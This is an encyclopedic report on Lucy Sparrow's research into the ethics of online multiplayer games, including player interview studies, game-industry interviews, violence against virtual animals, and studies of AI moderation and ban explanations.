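# Lucy Sparrow: Research on the Ethics of Online Games and AI Moderation

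## Education, university posts and links with the Centre for AI and Digital Ethics

Lucy A. Sparrow is a Lecturer in the School of Computing and Information Systems at the University of Melbourne, Australia. She studies the ethics of online multiplayer games and of the AI that game companies use to moderate them. Her staff profile, *Dr Lucy A. Sparrow*, lists 23 scholarly works. Most of the highlighted works concern games, but recent ones also cover teaching sustainability in IT degrees and AI tools that help older people tell their life stories.

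A multiplayer game is a digital game that several people play together or against one another, in this report usually online. Some players harass or insult others or deliberately spoil their play, which researchers and the industry call toxicity. Game companies respond with moderation, which means setting rules of conduct and enforcing them with measures such as warnings, mutes (which cut off a player's chat) and bans. In AI moderation, a machine-learning system detects misconduct and may also decide the response.

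Sparrow said in *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the university's magazine, Pursuit, that she was drawn to the subject because multiplayer games struck her as both "real" and "not real". They bring actual people together and create strong bonds between them, yet their norms often differ from those of the world outside. She has studied which outside norms still hold inside a game since her doctorate.

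### From Hong Kong to a doctorate in Melbourne

Sparrow took an honours degree and then a research master's at the University of Hong Kong, and later a PhD at Melbourne. The profile gives no years or subjects for these degrees. According to an undated author biography at The Conversation, written while she was a doctoral candidate, she had also held research and teaching positions at universities in Hong Kong and Australia and worked as an academic editor. The show notes to the podcast episode *92 - The Ethics of Virtual Worlds*, from the same period, also mention that she tutored in game design. Besides digital games, her interests then included virtual reality, tabletop roleplaying games and hybrid board games, which combine a physical board with digital parts.

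Sparrow's doctorate was in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how these should be designed. HCI is relevant to the ethics of games because a rule about insults only has effect through designed features, such as a report button, a chat filter or a penalty screen, and HCI researchers study how people respond to them. Sparrow's research draws on HCI, game studies, sociology, philosophy and game design, according to the University of Melbourne's project page *Ethics in multiplayer games and moderation*.

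She also joined a group with a long record of research on games. The University of Melbourne's list of HCI theses includes Greg Wadley's on voice in virtual worlds (2012), Marcus Carter's on treacherous play in the space game *EVE Online* (2015) and Mitchell Harrop's on the unwritten rules of online multiplayer games (2015). Carter and Harrop both studied conduct that a game's software permits but its players may not accept, a subject close to the one Sparrow started with.

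The project page lists five papers from her doctoral years, published between December 2019 and May 2021, on subjects from trolling to a groping case in virtual reality. Martin Gibbs and Michael Arnold co-wrote all five. Fraser Allison, who finished a doctorate in the same group in 2020, co-wrote one, and M. Antonellos co-wrote another. The last paper, on how the games industry sees its ethical problems, won a best paper award at the 2021 CHI conference, the largest in human-computer interaction.

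Sparrow was still a doctoral candidate in August 2021, according to an episode of the podcast Synthetic Society (2021) on harassment in games. She probably received her doctorate by 2023, since the university page for a project funded that year calls her Dr. The title of her thesis, its exact year and its supervisors remain unconfirmed. The group's list of theses ends in 2020, too early to include hers. Gibbs and Arnold are the obvious guesses for supervisors because they regularly published with her during her candidature, but co-authorship does not establish who supervised her, and the university's project page calls them members of the project team.

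### University posts

Sparrow's first documented post after her doctorate was Associate Lecturer, the most junior standard academic rank in Australia, in the School of Computing and Information Systems. She held it at the time of the 2023 project, and the page on multiplayer ethics still lists that title. Her current profile and her author page in Pursuit, the university's magazine, list her as Lecturer, the next rank up. The date of the promotion is unconfirmed.

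She is also Director of Design in the university's games research initiative. The University of Melbourne's *Melbourne Academic Games, Play, and Interactive Entertainment (MAGPIE)* describes three research programmes, on storytelling, design and participation. Sparrow's design programme covers the processes, frameworks and technologies used to make games, and the use of games research in other areas, including social media, education and aged care. Her work on storytelling with older adults fits the application to aged care better than the label "game ethics". Mahli-Ann Butt, who worked with her on AI moderation, directs the participation programme.

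### The Centre for AI and Digital Ethics

The Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Ethics (CAIDE) is a research centre founded by the university's Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology and Melbourne Law School. The faculties of Arts; Education; and Medicine, Dentistry and Health Sciences are members. The centre aims to build expertise in research, teaching, policy and regulation across these disciplines.

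CAIDE has few full-time staff and a larger circle of graduate researchers and visiting collaborators, according to its *People* page. The director, Jeannie Marie Paterson, is a law professor, and the two deputy directors, Simon Coghlan and Marc Cheong, teach digital ethics in computing. Six doctoral candidates each belong to two faculties, such as law and engineering or education and engineering. The centre's clearest link to Sparrow is through one of its rounds of seed funding, which are small grants that let a team try out an idea before seeking larger sums.

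The 2023 grant round had the theme "Automated Expertise". Sparrow's project was one of the winners, and CAIDE describes it in *Playing with the “Judge, Jury and Executioner”*. The team crossed faculties, as the centre was set up to encourage. Sparrow came from computing, Butt from the School of Culture and Communication in Arts, and Ren Galwey was studying for a Juris Doctor, a graduate law degree, at the law school. CAIDE's description does not include the size of the grant.

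The case for funding the project began with large game companies' adoption of tools such as ToxMod and Bodyguard.ai, which look for toxicity without waiting for a player to complain. Human moderation is expensive and slow, and it wears moderators down. However, the automated tools can record what players write and say, and few players know how the tools work. The team asked how players, human moderators and the companies that make the tools understand the role of AI in moderation, and which ethical issues matter most. The project addressed the funding round's theme by asking whether software should work alongside human moderators' expertise or replace it.

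For the first of the plan's two phases, the team proposed 20 interviews and a study of the tool companies' public documents. They would analyse the interviews using reflexive thematic analysis, a method that the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed. Researchers read the transcripts closely, label relevant passages with short codes, and develop the codes into broader themes, going back to the transcripts as they do so. In some other forms of thematic analysis, two people code the same text and researchers then measure how far they agree. Braun and Clarke reject that test for the reflexive form. They hold that researchers help create themes rather than simply find them in the data, and should acknowledge their part in doing so. The method suits a question about how people understand AI moderation, but it cannot show what share of all players holds a given view. The same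 limit applies to much of Sparrow's work.

For the second phase, the team planned three or four co-design workshops with 15 to 20 interviewees, industry experts and researchers to explore other uses for AI in moderation. In co-design, researchers design a system together with the people who would use it or be affected by it. Participants can sketch or argue for something that does not exist yet, rather than only judging what exists as they would in an interview, and the researchers use these proposals in the design. Sparrow has since used co-design with girls and young women and with older adults.

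The work became the Games and Artificial Intelligence Moderation project (GAIM), which Sparrow led. Its main paper, *Towards Ethical AI Moderation in Multiplayer Games* (Sparrow, Galwey and colleagues, 2024), draws on two expert workshops and 26 interviews, more interviews than the team had proposed. A further project, AI Ally, followed. *Co Creating AI Tools for Inclusive Online Environments* (Galwey, Jovic and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Ally as GAIM's successor.

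The other documented link is an older, personal one. As a doctoral candidate, Sparrow wrote a paper with Coghlan on the ethics of violence against animals in video games; the podcast's show notes list it among her work. Coghlan is now a deputy director of CAIDE and one of two leaders of its research theme on the ethics of interacting with machines, but their collaboration does not amount to a post at the centre for Sparrow.

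It is unconfirmed whether Sparrow ever held a research fellowship at CAIDE. In June 2026 the centre's people page did not list her under any heading, including staff, theme leaders, research collaborators and associates. It did not list Butt or Galwey either, which suggests that receiving a seed grant is not enough to be listed. The page does include Bjørn Nansen of the HCI group, so researchers in Sparrow's field can be listed. It covers only current members, so it would not show an earlier, temporary appointment. The available evidence shows only that the centre funded Sparrow and that she has written with one of its leaders.

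### Collaborators

Gibbs and Arnold were Sparrow's main co-authors in the early work. Gibbs is a professor in Sparrow's school. Arnold is a professor in the School of Historical and Philosophical Studies, according to the affiliations in the three researchers' paper *The Ethics of Multiplayer Game Design and Community Management* (2021). Gibbs and Arnold between them covered the technical and philosophical sides of the doctoral papers, including *Ludic Ethics*, an article the three wrote on how players negotiate right and wrong. Gibbs still collaborates with Sparrow and is an investigator on the storytelling project.

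Coghlan's training is more unusual for a computing school. According to an author note from the bookseller Akademibokhandeln, he is a moral philosopher and former veterinarian who writes about how AI affects humans, animals and the environment. That background makes him an apt co-author for a paper on killing animals in games. Sparrow's author page at Pursuit includes an article for general readers on the same subject, which uses dogs in the building game *Minecraft* as its example.

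Sparrow's collaborators changed from 2023. Butt, who studies diversity in videogame cultures and industries, brings game studies to the moderation projects. Galwey began as the law student on the seed project, was second author of the 2024 paper and by January 2025 was first author of the conference paper on GAIM and AI Ally. Dahlia Jovic worked on both papers, and Eduardo Oliveira, also at Melbourne, joined for the second. Sparrow and T. Holland co-wrote a 2026 chapter in *Winning Hearts and Minds* on the ethics of trophies, the badges players earn for achievements in games.

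### Grants and awards

Sparrow's profile lists three grants. The earliest, from 2023, supports AI Ally, a project in which girls and young women help design an AI tool against harassment. It is listed as domestic funding from outside the national research councils. The second, from 2024, supports the co-design of digital storytelling with older adults and is the most competitive of the three. It is a Discovery Projects grant from the Australian Research Council, the country's main public funder of non-medical research. According to Melissa Rogerson's page, *Dr Melissa Rogerson*, the grant runs from 2024 to 2027 and its investigators are Jenny Waycott, Rogerson, Sparrow and Gibbs. Rogerson is a senior lecturer in HCI at Melbourne who specialises in board games.

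The third entry, dated 2027, gives only the name of a scheme, "2026_7 Research Impetus Grants", and no project, so it is unclear what Sparrow will use the money for. The CAIDE seed grant is not among the three entries.

The profile also lists three honours from 2024, two from CHI PLAY, an HCI conference on games and play, and one from MobileHCI, which deals with mobile devices. It names the conferences but doesn't give the reason for any of the awards. The main GAIM paper appeared in that year's CHI PLAY proceedings, so one of the awards may be for that paper. But conferences of this kind also honour good peer reviewers, and the profile highlights no 2024 MobileHCI paper that could account for the third award. The CHI 2021 best paper award is the only prize that the record links to a specific work.

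## Studies of right and wrong in online games, 2019 to 2021

Sparrow's early papers concern acts that a game's software allows but other players resent, such as swindling someone out of in-game gold or griefing (deliberately disrupting other people's play, often for fun). Philosophers had argued that such acts need moral scrutiny because they can hurt a real person, while several empirical studies had concluded that players set morality aside when they play. Sparrow, Gibbs and Arnold asked players how they judge these acts, then asked similar questions of the people who design and run games. In a separate philosophical paper, Sparrow and Simon Coghlan considered violence against virtual animals, where there may be no human victim.

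### Twenty players and a crashed wedding

*Ludic Ethics* ("ludic" means to do with play) draws on 20 face-to-face interviews from 2019. Sparrow and colleagues advertised on Facebook and around the Melbourne campus, and later on a forum for older gamers because few people over 30 had responded. More than 70 people replied, and the researchers deliberately chose a mixed group of nine women, ten men and one non-binary person, aged 18 to 50, who played between one and 40 hours a week. Each interview lasted an hour, and ten of the players came back for focus groups.

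The interviews centred on four vignettes that the researchers based on real controversies. They were about a player who cheats another out of gold, a player who gropes a teammate's avatar in virtual reality, a teammate who refuses to switch to a more useful character, and a wedding. After each story, Sparrow asked whether anyone had done wrong. She then changed the details, asking, for instance, whether it would matter if the victim had lost real money.

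In rough outline, the wedding story is about a couple getting married in an online social world in front of guests from their community. Just as they say their vows, a group from a rival community arrives and sets off a virtual weapon called Devastating Goo.

Many players began by asking whether the attack was part of the game. Anna, 23, thought it was, because the software allows one community to attack another, but Karen, 25, thought that if the software allows this, someone should change it. Jimmy, 40, appealed to the game's purpose, saying that people who enter an arena built for conflict can't expect the enemy to stand by while they are off guard. Owen, 24, accepted killing in competitive play but thought it could become wrong if the victims had built real friendships there, which the wider community ought to respect. Sparrow and colleagues call this theme *game boundaries*, which covers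 what the mechanics permit, what the game is for and what its community considers good manners. Many interviewees cared much less about the written rules. Some of the disagreement may come from the story, since the wedding takes place on a social platform and Jimmy answered as if it were built for combat.

A second theme, *consequences for play*, concerns whether an act spoils or enriches the game. Vera, 21, thought that crashing a wedding could be fun and might bring the rival communities closer. Greg, 46, enjoyed disruptions that turn into good stories, but objected to griefing that slows a game so much that nobody can play. Several players also worried that if developers restricted what griefers can do, they would restrict everyone else too.

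The researchers used the category *player sensibilities* for judgements about whether people had acted in the right spirit. Zoe, 37, took it as a sign of intent when a whole rival team arrived at once, because that takes planning. Anna also judged sexual taunts by the effort involved, tolerating a quick gesture but not an elaborate one. Players expected something of victims as well. Scott, 20, thought newcomers should learn to read a community's norms, even in a toxic game.

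The last theme is *virtuality*, the difference it makes that events happen in a digital world. Wren, 37, thought the wedding attack was less bad if everything the attackers destroyed could be restored. Scott felt some distance between himself and the character he controlled. Bella, 50, rejected that distinction altogether, because for many people the game is the real world.

### Ludomorality and "it's just a game"

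Together, the four themes make up what Sparrow and colleagues call *ludomorality*, the moral framework that players draw from the meaning of being in a digital game. Players argue about the themes rather than holding them as shared values. The researchers compare the themes to harm in utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences. Utilitarians agree that harm matters but argue over what counts as harm. Similarly, two players can agree that an act is acceptable only if it is part of the game but disagree about whether swindling is part of the game.

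This differs from moral disengagement, which earlier researchers had used to explain bad behaviour in games. On that account, players say "it's just a game" to distance themselves from what they do, and stop treating it as a moral question. The interviewees used the phrase a number of times, and many laughed at the vignettes. But some who laughed then said the act was wrong, and the authors report that expressions of discomfort or disgust were more common than the phrase. A player who defends the wedding attack as part of the game has to say why it is, and another player can dispute the reason.

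The interviews are good evidence that players can reason in this way, but weaker evidence that they do so during a match, since anyone who reads a moral story and is asked whether it was wrong is likely to give a moral answer. The study therefore undermines the strong claim that players treat games as moral vacuums, but it doesn't rule out that many of them often do.

Small samples also limit the conclusions. Twenty long interviews can reveal a kind of reasoning that survey designers would not have thought to ask about, and can show how one person's reasons fit together, but they cannot show how common each kind of reasoning is. They also cannot show whether women and men or younger and older players reason differently, because a sample chosen for variety contains only a few people of each kind. Sparrow and her co-authors suggest quantitative surveys as a next step.

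In an earlier paper, *Apathetic Villagers and the Trolls Who Love Them*, Sparrow, Gibbs and Arnold (2019) presented work in progress on player amorality from part of the same interviews. By the time they completed the analysis, they preferred to describe their interviewees' apparent amorality as ludomorality.

### The groping case

The groping vignette tested the limits of game-based reasons. Tom, 28, had said that players may do whatever a game allows, but he made an exception for groping, which he found insulting and outside the point of the game. Others struggled to explain their reaction. Caleb, 37, knew that the act was wrong but felt a disconnect because the avatars were computer-generated. Many interviewees called it sexual harassment, which the authors took as a sign that players increasingly regard some acts as wrong in any game.

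The story came from a real case. In 2016, a woman writing as Jordan Belamire described playing *QuiVr*, a virtual reality archery game, with a teammate who heard her voice, followed her and made grabbing motions at her avatar's chest and crotch. He continued after she told him to stop, and she eventually quit. The developers responded by adding a "power gesture" that makes nearby players fade from view.

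Sparrow first approached the case as a philosophical problem. In *The moral (im)permissibility of groping in virtual reality games* (2019), Sparrow classed it as an "unwanted digitally-enacted sexual interaction" and examined it using three criteria for wrongful acts in virtual worlds that J. Dunn proposed in 2012. In Dunn's account, it matters whether players identify with their avatars, whether they consent and what an act contributes to play, among other things.

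In *From ‘Silly’ to ‘Scumbag’*, Sparrow, Antonellos and colleagues (2020) then studied how other people had reacted to Belamire's article. They collected 339 comments by 203 people from three discussions of it on Reddit forums about virtual reality. They excluded jokes, personal attacks, deleted posts and other unusable comments, then sorted the remaining 265 by main subject. In the largest group, 97 comments, people tried to work out what kind of act Belamire had described. Another 85 comments were about what anyone should do about it, 71 were about whether it was wrong, and 12 were about the future of the technology.

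Commenters often compared the groping with teabagging, in which a player crouches repeatedly over a defeated opponent's head to mimic a sexual act. Many players tolerate this as a joke. One commenter replied that teabaggers do it to anyone, whereas this man had picked out a woman after hearing her voice. Commenters also disagreed about remedies. Some thought she should simply have muted him or taken off the headset, while others asked why she should be the one to leave.

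The clearest disagreement was over what to call the act. Of the 42 comments that took a position on whether it was sexual assault, 37 said it was not, while 26 of the 38 that took a position on sexual harassment said it was. Those who rejected the word "assault" pointed in particular to the safety of a virtual environment, which a player can leave at any time, and to the lack of physical contact.

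These figures describe comments rather than people. Nine prolific users each posted between eight and 22 comments in a single discussion, and some kept repeating that the act was not assault or not very serious, which may have inflated the share of comments taking that view. The two coders agreed on how to sort only 49.6% of comments at first and 72.6% after revising their instructions, which is enough to support tentative conclusions. The study is most useful for showing that people who cared about virtual reality did not agree on what to call the act, and so did not agree on how serious it was.

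### The people who make the games

When players disagree about what belongs in a game, its makers have to decide what the software will allow and whom to punish. Sparrow and colleagues studied the makers' perspective in the 2021 paper that won the best paper award at CHI, interviewing 21 game professionals by video for about an hour each. Most worked in design, development or production, and others in community management, marketing, public relations or engineering. The researchers left out roles such as sound design, where people rarely make ethical decisions about players. Sparrow also asked the interviewees to respond to statements drawn from the player study, such as one that players and developers are largely helpless against bad behaviour.

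The analysis produced five themes. The first is that ethics competes with getting the game to work. Beau, who worked in public relations, recalled men sexually harassing a woman in a game by making gestures with their characters. The gestures used only running and jumping, which developers can't easily remove. Jason, a developer, said it was hard to fit safety features into a schedule that was already full. Every suggestion meant extra work for a colleague, so he had to make a case for each one. In large companies, the community managers, who hear most from players, may have little contact with the people who build the mechanics.

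Another theme is uncertainty about where to draw the line. Everyone interviewed agreed that some conduct is unacceptable, chiefly cheating, hacking and severe abuse. For less serious conduct, they relied on judgement. George, who made games at a small studio, accepted taunts about an opponent's skill but not their weight. Such distinctions seemed like common sense to the interviewees, but they often depend on a player's intention, which is hard to read in a fast online match.

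Acting on ethical concerns can also be expensive and dangerous. Mitchell described how hard it is to deal with abusive players when a studio head protects them because they spend a lot. Many interviewees had received death or rape threats. One community manager, who had previously handled complaints from energy company customers whose power had been cut off, thought he had received more death threats in games.

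The remaining themes concern the limits of the job. People who had joined the industry to make entertainment found themselves governing large populations without training or shared guidance. Tara, a community manager, compared her role to running for office. Nobody expected to get rid of toxicity completely. In the card game *Hearthstone*, for example, players taunt one another by sarcastically sending friendly preset messages such as "Well Played". The authors conclude that ethical design is a "wicked problem", a term from social policy for a problem that people cannot state clearly, that involves conflicting values, and whose solutions may have confusing effects elsewhere.

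Their five recommendations are prompts for discussion rather than rules:

- **Foresight and planning.** Teams should expect toxicity from the start and test how players might hurt one another, as well as whether the game works. Game design courses should cover ethics and community management.
- **Support for community managers.** They need training, protection, mental health support and closer contact with the rest of the team.
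- **Agency over interactivity.** Players should be able to limit their contact with others, for instance by blocking people, turning off chat or choosing a server with different rules.
- **Unpacking ethical values.** A word such as "integrity" settles nothing until a team has worked out what it requires in their game.
- **Adaptability.** Teams should revise their rules as players and technology change, while keeping a clear minimum standard.

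None of this comes from a trial of the recommendations, and the *Hearthstone* example shows that people can still be unpleasant when chat is restricted to preset phrases. The authors acknowledge that griefers can still act without chat. The earlier measures they review had mixed results, which is another reason for caution. Blizzard's researchers reportedly attributed a 40% drop in disruptive behaviour to an *Overwatch* system that lets players commend one another. But Riot Games abandoned a *League of Legends* scheme in which players voted on reported misconduct, after it proved slow and sometimes badly wrong.

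The sample also lacked anyone with experience of massively multiplayer roleplaying games, the persistent online worlds where many of the classic griefing cases took place. Some interviewees held back details about their employers, and people who agree to an hour-long interview about ethics are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The interviews show that these obstacles exist in some studios and how they work, but not whether small studios face them more often than large ones.

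### Why virtual animals might matter more

Sparrow's paper with Coghlan, *The "Digital Animal Intuition"*, uses a different method. It is a philosophical argument, so its conclusion depends on its premises and not on a sample. Coghlan and Sparrow (2020), in *You wouldn’t hit a dog, so why would you kill one*, presented the case to general readers. They quoted a player who felt so bad about killing animals that he or she tried to shoot riders without hitting their horses, and another who killed humans in games all the time and saw no reason to care about animals. Coghlan and Sparrow side with the first player. Their argument runs as follows:

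1. Games often present animals as more disposable than people. Players kill them for materials or trophies, or to complete a quest.
2. Outside games, people routinely treat animals badly and many ignore it. Factory farms, live export ships and the killing of unwanted pets are the authors' examples. Other humans are not generally invisible in this way.
3. A game that presents a group as disposable is more likely to reinforce disrespect where such disrespect is already common and few people notice it.
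4. Violence against virtual animals is therefore more likely to promote disrespect for real animals than violence against virtual humans is to promote disrespect for real people.
5. It counts morally against a portrayal that it promotes disrespect for living beings.

So, other things being equal, violence against virtual animals may be more troubling than violence against virtual humans. Coghlan and Sparrow do not state the general principle about existing disrespect, but the comparison with humans depends on something like it.

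The description of games is plausible. In *Dragon Age: Inquisition*, companions approve or disapprove of many of the player's choices, but they do not seem to react similarly when the player harms peaceful wild animals. Van Ooijen (2019), in *Hunting, Killing, Crafting*, likewise examined the ordinary hunting mechanics of open-world games, where violence against animals is less conspicuous, rather than the most shocking scenes. One exception is *Red Dead Redemption*, where a player who kills their own horse loses as much "honour" as one who kills an innocent person.

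The argument concerns how people's attitudes to animals affect living animals, so it isn't answered by the "amoralist" objection that nothing in a game can be wrong because no living being gets hurt. A more serious objection is that there is too little evidence that games change these attitudes. Social scientists have argued for years over whether violent games make people more antisocial, and Coghlan and Sparrow concede that there is no conclusive evidence of a causal link. Writing alone in The Veterinarian's *Vet Ethics* (2021), Coghlan called the evidence that games lead players to commit violence weak, or at least strongly contested. If killing large numbers of virtual people has no proven effect on attitudes to people, it is unclear why killing virtual sheep would affect attitudes to sheep.

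The authors reply that the issue may be less whether games numb players to violence than whether games promote particular ethical messages. They also argue that context matters, because most players live among people and know that murder is wrong, whereas treating animals as tools is an ordinary part of life that a game can make seem more normal. In his later article, Coghlan added that animals are more vulnerable than most humans. He recognised that children and minority groups are vulnerable too, and suggested that this may be why games often don't let players single them out for violence.

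The reply from context explains why games might affect attitudes to animals more than attitudes to people, but it doesn't show that they affect either. Saying that games send messages doesn't avoid the problem, because a message can promote disrespect only if some players absorb it. The influence could also run the other way, with designers treating animals as resources because they and their customers already see them that way. Where disrespect is already very common, a game may add little to it. The fourth step is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, and the conclusion holds only if it is true. Coghlan and Sparrow ask scientists to investigate whether games help or hinder respect for animals. *You wouldn’t hit a dog, so why kill one in Minecraft?*, a parallel version of their article in The Conversation, also limits the possible effect to "many players".

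In a guest post on the website Aesthetics for Birds, the philosopher Christopher Bartel argued that a malicious attitude towards other people is wrong even if nobody acts on it, and that what players do to an image can reveal such an attitude. Applied to animals, this argument would make some virtual cruelty wrong even if it has no effect on later behaviour. But it would cover only players who hold the attitude, and someone who kills a virtual sheep for its wool may feel no malice. Coghlan and Sparrow worry most about this kind of routine, thoughtless killing.

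They would like designers to consider portraying animals in ways that encourage respect, or at least don't discourage it, and players to notice how the games they enjoy portray animals. They do not call for bans or boycotts.

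## Studies of AI moderation in online games, 2023 to 2026

The game professionals in the 2021 industry study often had to decide whether a remark was banter or abuse. By 2023, large companies were using software for part of that work. Romhányi (2026) notes in *Technologies of Social Safety and Moderation in Multiplayer Online Games*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Irvine, that Activision uses ToxMod to monitor voice chat in *Call of Duty* and Rockstar Games uses it in *GTA Online*. Other systems monitor how people play. Faceit, a platform for competitive matches, trained its Minerva system to detect players who deliberately block someone else's movement, according to PC Gamer's *AI is listening*.

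Sparrow's GAIM project, which CAIDE funded, examined concerns about AI moderation tools, including players' frustration at punishments they didn't understand. The project's original title included the phrase "judge, jury and executioner", which fits a system that detects an offence, decides who is guilty and imposes the penalty.

### Four metaphors for AI moderation

For the project's main paper, Sparrow and colleagues interviewed 26 players and industry professionals and held two workshops with experts. Taylor Hardwick joined Sparrow, Galwey, Jovic and Butt as a co-author. The team had planned to use reflexive thematic analysis but instead used template analysis, a related method in which researchers start with a provisional set of codes and revise it as they read. They organised what people told them into four metaphors.

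The *unreliable police force* covers participants' views of AI as enforcing rules and responding to violations. Some thought it made games safer, while others doubted its competence or feared that it would overreach. In an article that Stuff (2024) republished from The Conversation, Sparrow and two colleagues gave examples that fit both complaints. Players said that nobody answered their reports of toxic behaviour, and one responded to the idea of AI in voice chat with "my god, is that even legal?" Sparrow and her colleagues answered that it is legal and already happens in popular games.

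The *unscrupulous governor* is about who makes the rules. Players suspected that companies had hidden agendas and imposed rules from above, sometimes against the interests of the community. The industry professionals debated who should design and run the systems. More accurate detection would not settle this complaint, since a system can accurately enforce a bad rule.

The *uncaring judge* concerns how AI decides on punishments. Participants disagreed about whether software's lack of emotion makes it more or less consistent than a human moderator. Many could not understand how it reached decisions or work out how to appeal.

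The *untiring assistant* is the most favourable of the four. Participants valued software that can deal with toxic messages all day without the stress that wears people down. But they thought it better suited to helping human moderators than to making important decisions alone.

Three of the metaphors come from law and government, so they lead people to expect certain things, as they expect a court to give reasons and hear appeals. A game company could reply that it runs a private service, and that a temporary ban is more like a club suspending a member. That reply has some force against demands for a full hearing but is weaker against the demand for reasons, because a decent club would also tell a member what he had done.

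The paper's ethical concerns are transparency, fairness and inclusion, privacy, and collaboration between humans and AI. On a poster about the study, Sparrow and colleagues recommend that companies explain clearly how their systems reach decisions, build tools that allow for the diversity of players and avoid bias, collect no more data than they need, and combine the efficiency of AI with human judgement in complex cases.

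These aims can conflict. To distinguish harassment from a joke between friends, a moderator may need to know how two players usually talk to each other, which means keeping more of their conversations. A human reviewer also needs a record of the incident. The recommendations don't settle how much privacy players should give up for a fairer decision.

The interviews are also better evidence about how people see AI moderation than about how well it works. A banned player usually can't tell whether a program or a person imposed the ban. Romhányi's participants had the same difficulty, and one who complained about wrongful flags in a game by Riot Games was not sure that Riot used AI at all. Some complaints about AI moderation may therefore be about moderation in general.

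### Roles other than enforcer

Sparrow's team also asked what AI could do besides punish. In the poster, they suggest four roles: teacher, guardian, advocate and upstander (a bystander who steps in to help the target of abuse). Galwey and colleagues add the gardener in their conference paper on GAIM and the later AI Ally project. They also mention that the GAIM team studied moderation on Discord servers, where many players talk outside the game.

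*Beyond the Enforcer* (Galwey, Sparrow and Butt, 2025) covers these alternatives most fully. It reports on four co-design workshops with 16 people, a mix of online game players and AI experts. Participants came up with metaphors for AI's role, then designed moderation systems on worksheets with prompts about users, interfaces and main features. The poster also mentions four workshops, including a pilot, which are probably the same ones. The 2024 paper reports only two expert workshops, which may be among the four, so the project did not necessarily hold six.

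The paper features three designs, based on the metaphors of an all-seeing eye, a non-player character (NPC) and a cleaner:

- **The all-seeing eye.** The image suggests a moderator that misses nothing. It promises to solve the problem of unanswered reports, but it also makes the surveillance that worried the interviewees hard to ignore.
- **The NPC.** An NPC is a character that software controls, such as a shopkeeper or a guard. As a model for moderation, it suggests an AI that players meet inside the game's world instead of in a penalty notice.
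- **The cleaner.** A cleaner removes a mess without necessarily punishing whoever made it. In a game, the obvious equivalent is removing abuse from the chat.

Romhányi's study is an independent check on the NPC idea. In 2025 she ran five focus groups with 28 players about AI that intervenes during a match. All the groups preferred help that was part of the game world to a separate moderation tool, and they found the idea of AI moderation more acceptable when it involved familiar game characters. They also liked the idea of an AI that would defend a player from teammates' blame by pointing out what the player had contributed. But several expected such help to backfire. A highly ranked *Valorant* player thought advice from an AI would make him angrier, because he already knew what to do.

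The focus group participants also had a strong habit of thinking in terms of punishment. When Romhányi asked them to imagine a world without technical limits, they still began with mutes, bans and separate servers for toxic players. One said they had no "frame of reference" for anything else. The groups came to favour supportive ideas later, after Romhányi had steered them towards such ideas. The participants were mostly aged 18 to 22 and many were studying game design or informatics, so they may have been unusually open to new designs.

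*Beyond the Enforcer* has a similar limit. It looks for alternatives to the police officer as a model for moderation, and its workshops show what people can imagine when asked, but not that most players would choose these systems over bans. The seriousness of the conduct also matters. Romhányi's groups mainly discussed insults between teammates and players who deliberately lose matches. A friendly NPC might calm an angry teammate, but it is hard to imagine one dealing with someone who sends rape threats.

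### Explaining a ban

In *Explaining Toxicity in Multiplayer Games*, Holland, Sparrow and Smith (2025) set out a plan to test better ways of explaining bans to players. Timothy Holland was then a master's student in computer science at Melbourne, where Wally Smith also works. The paper cites earlier research showing that punished players often act in good faith and search online forums to find out what they did. Such players might change their behaviour if the company told them.

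The plan drew on explainable AI, a field that develops ways to make automated decisions understandable to the people they affect. It compared three types of explanation:

- A *referential* explanation shows the player the offending chat message. Games such as *League of Legends* already do this.
- A *counterfactual* explanation shows what would have to change for the decision to be different. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that another $10,000 of income would have secured the loan. In a game, the player would see an edited version of the message that the system would have accepted.
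- An *attribution* explanation highlights the words that counted most towards the decision.

The researchers also planned to vary how players receive the explanation. A static version shows a notice on the screen, a conversational version lets players put questions to a chatbot, and an explorative version lets them try out other messages to see how the system would classify them. The explorative version gives players the most insight into the system, but an abuser could use it to find insults that the system doesn't catch.

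Three types of explanation and three styles of delivery make nine combinations, but the finished experiment compared six explanations of an automated temporary ban. *Explainable Moderation in Multiplayer Games* (Holland, Sparrow and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Sarah Webber joined the team for this study, and they wrote the paper for the 2026 CHI conference in Barcelona. They measured how fair players thought the decision was and how they felt about it, and used reflexive thematic analysis to interpret the players' views. The 2025 plan was for adult players to rate fictional ban notices in a within-subjects design, where each person sees several versions and researchers compare that person's ratings.

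The explainable-AI methods brought only minor benefits over the best explanation that games already use. According to the abstract, including evidence for the ban was fundamental to improving perceived fairness and players' emotional response. The abstract does not give the sample size or the size of the effects, so it does not show how much fairer a ban seems when the explanation includes evidence.

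An invented example suggests why evidence might matter so much. Sam logs in and finds that he has been banned for three days. The notice gives only the length of the ban and a general reason, a breach of the community rules. Sam has played nine matches that week, and he argued with strangers in two of them and jokingly swore at a friend in a third. He doesn't know which match led to the ban, or whether some opponents reported him because they lost. He doesn't know what to write in an appeal, and he may well decide that the system is broken.

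Suppose the notice also includes the date of the match and the message he sent, in which he told a teammate that she was useless and should delete the game. Sam may still think three days is harsh, but he knows what he did and can avoid doing it again. If the notice had quoted the joke to his friend instead, he could have explained the mistake in an appeal. Highlighting the word "useless" or offering a politer version of the sentence would add little, because he can already see what was wrong with the message.

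This is probably why the more sophisticated methods made little difference. They explain how a classifier reached its result, whereas a banned player first wants to know what the accusation is and whether it is true. The best existing notices already provide that information if they quote the chat. This finding may not apply to conduct that is harder to quote. A player banned for deliberately losing could watch a recording of the match and still not know why the system flagged his play as deliberate. In that case, explaining how the system reached its result might help more.

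If the final study kept the fictional notices, its results call for further caution, because someone who reads about an imaginary ban has lost no playing time and has no reputation to defend. Real offenders may be less willing to accept the evidence. Players may also see a ban as fair without behaving better afterward, so researchers would have to follow them after their bans to measure any change in conduct. Outside games, *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) found that explanations made moderation seem fairer in some scenarios but not in others.

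### Does AI moderation do more harm than good?

All these studies assume that game companies will use AI in some form. *AI moderation will cause more harm than good*, a GamesIndustry.biz opinion article from the time of a 2022 research agreement between Ubisoft and Riot Games, challenges that assumption. It mainly argues that players will learn to exploit any automated system. Because swear words often accompany abuse, a model learns to rely on them as a shortcut. A bully can then get a victim banned by tormenting them in polite language until they swear back. The article also argues that executives use the promise of AI as an excuse not to pay for human moderators.

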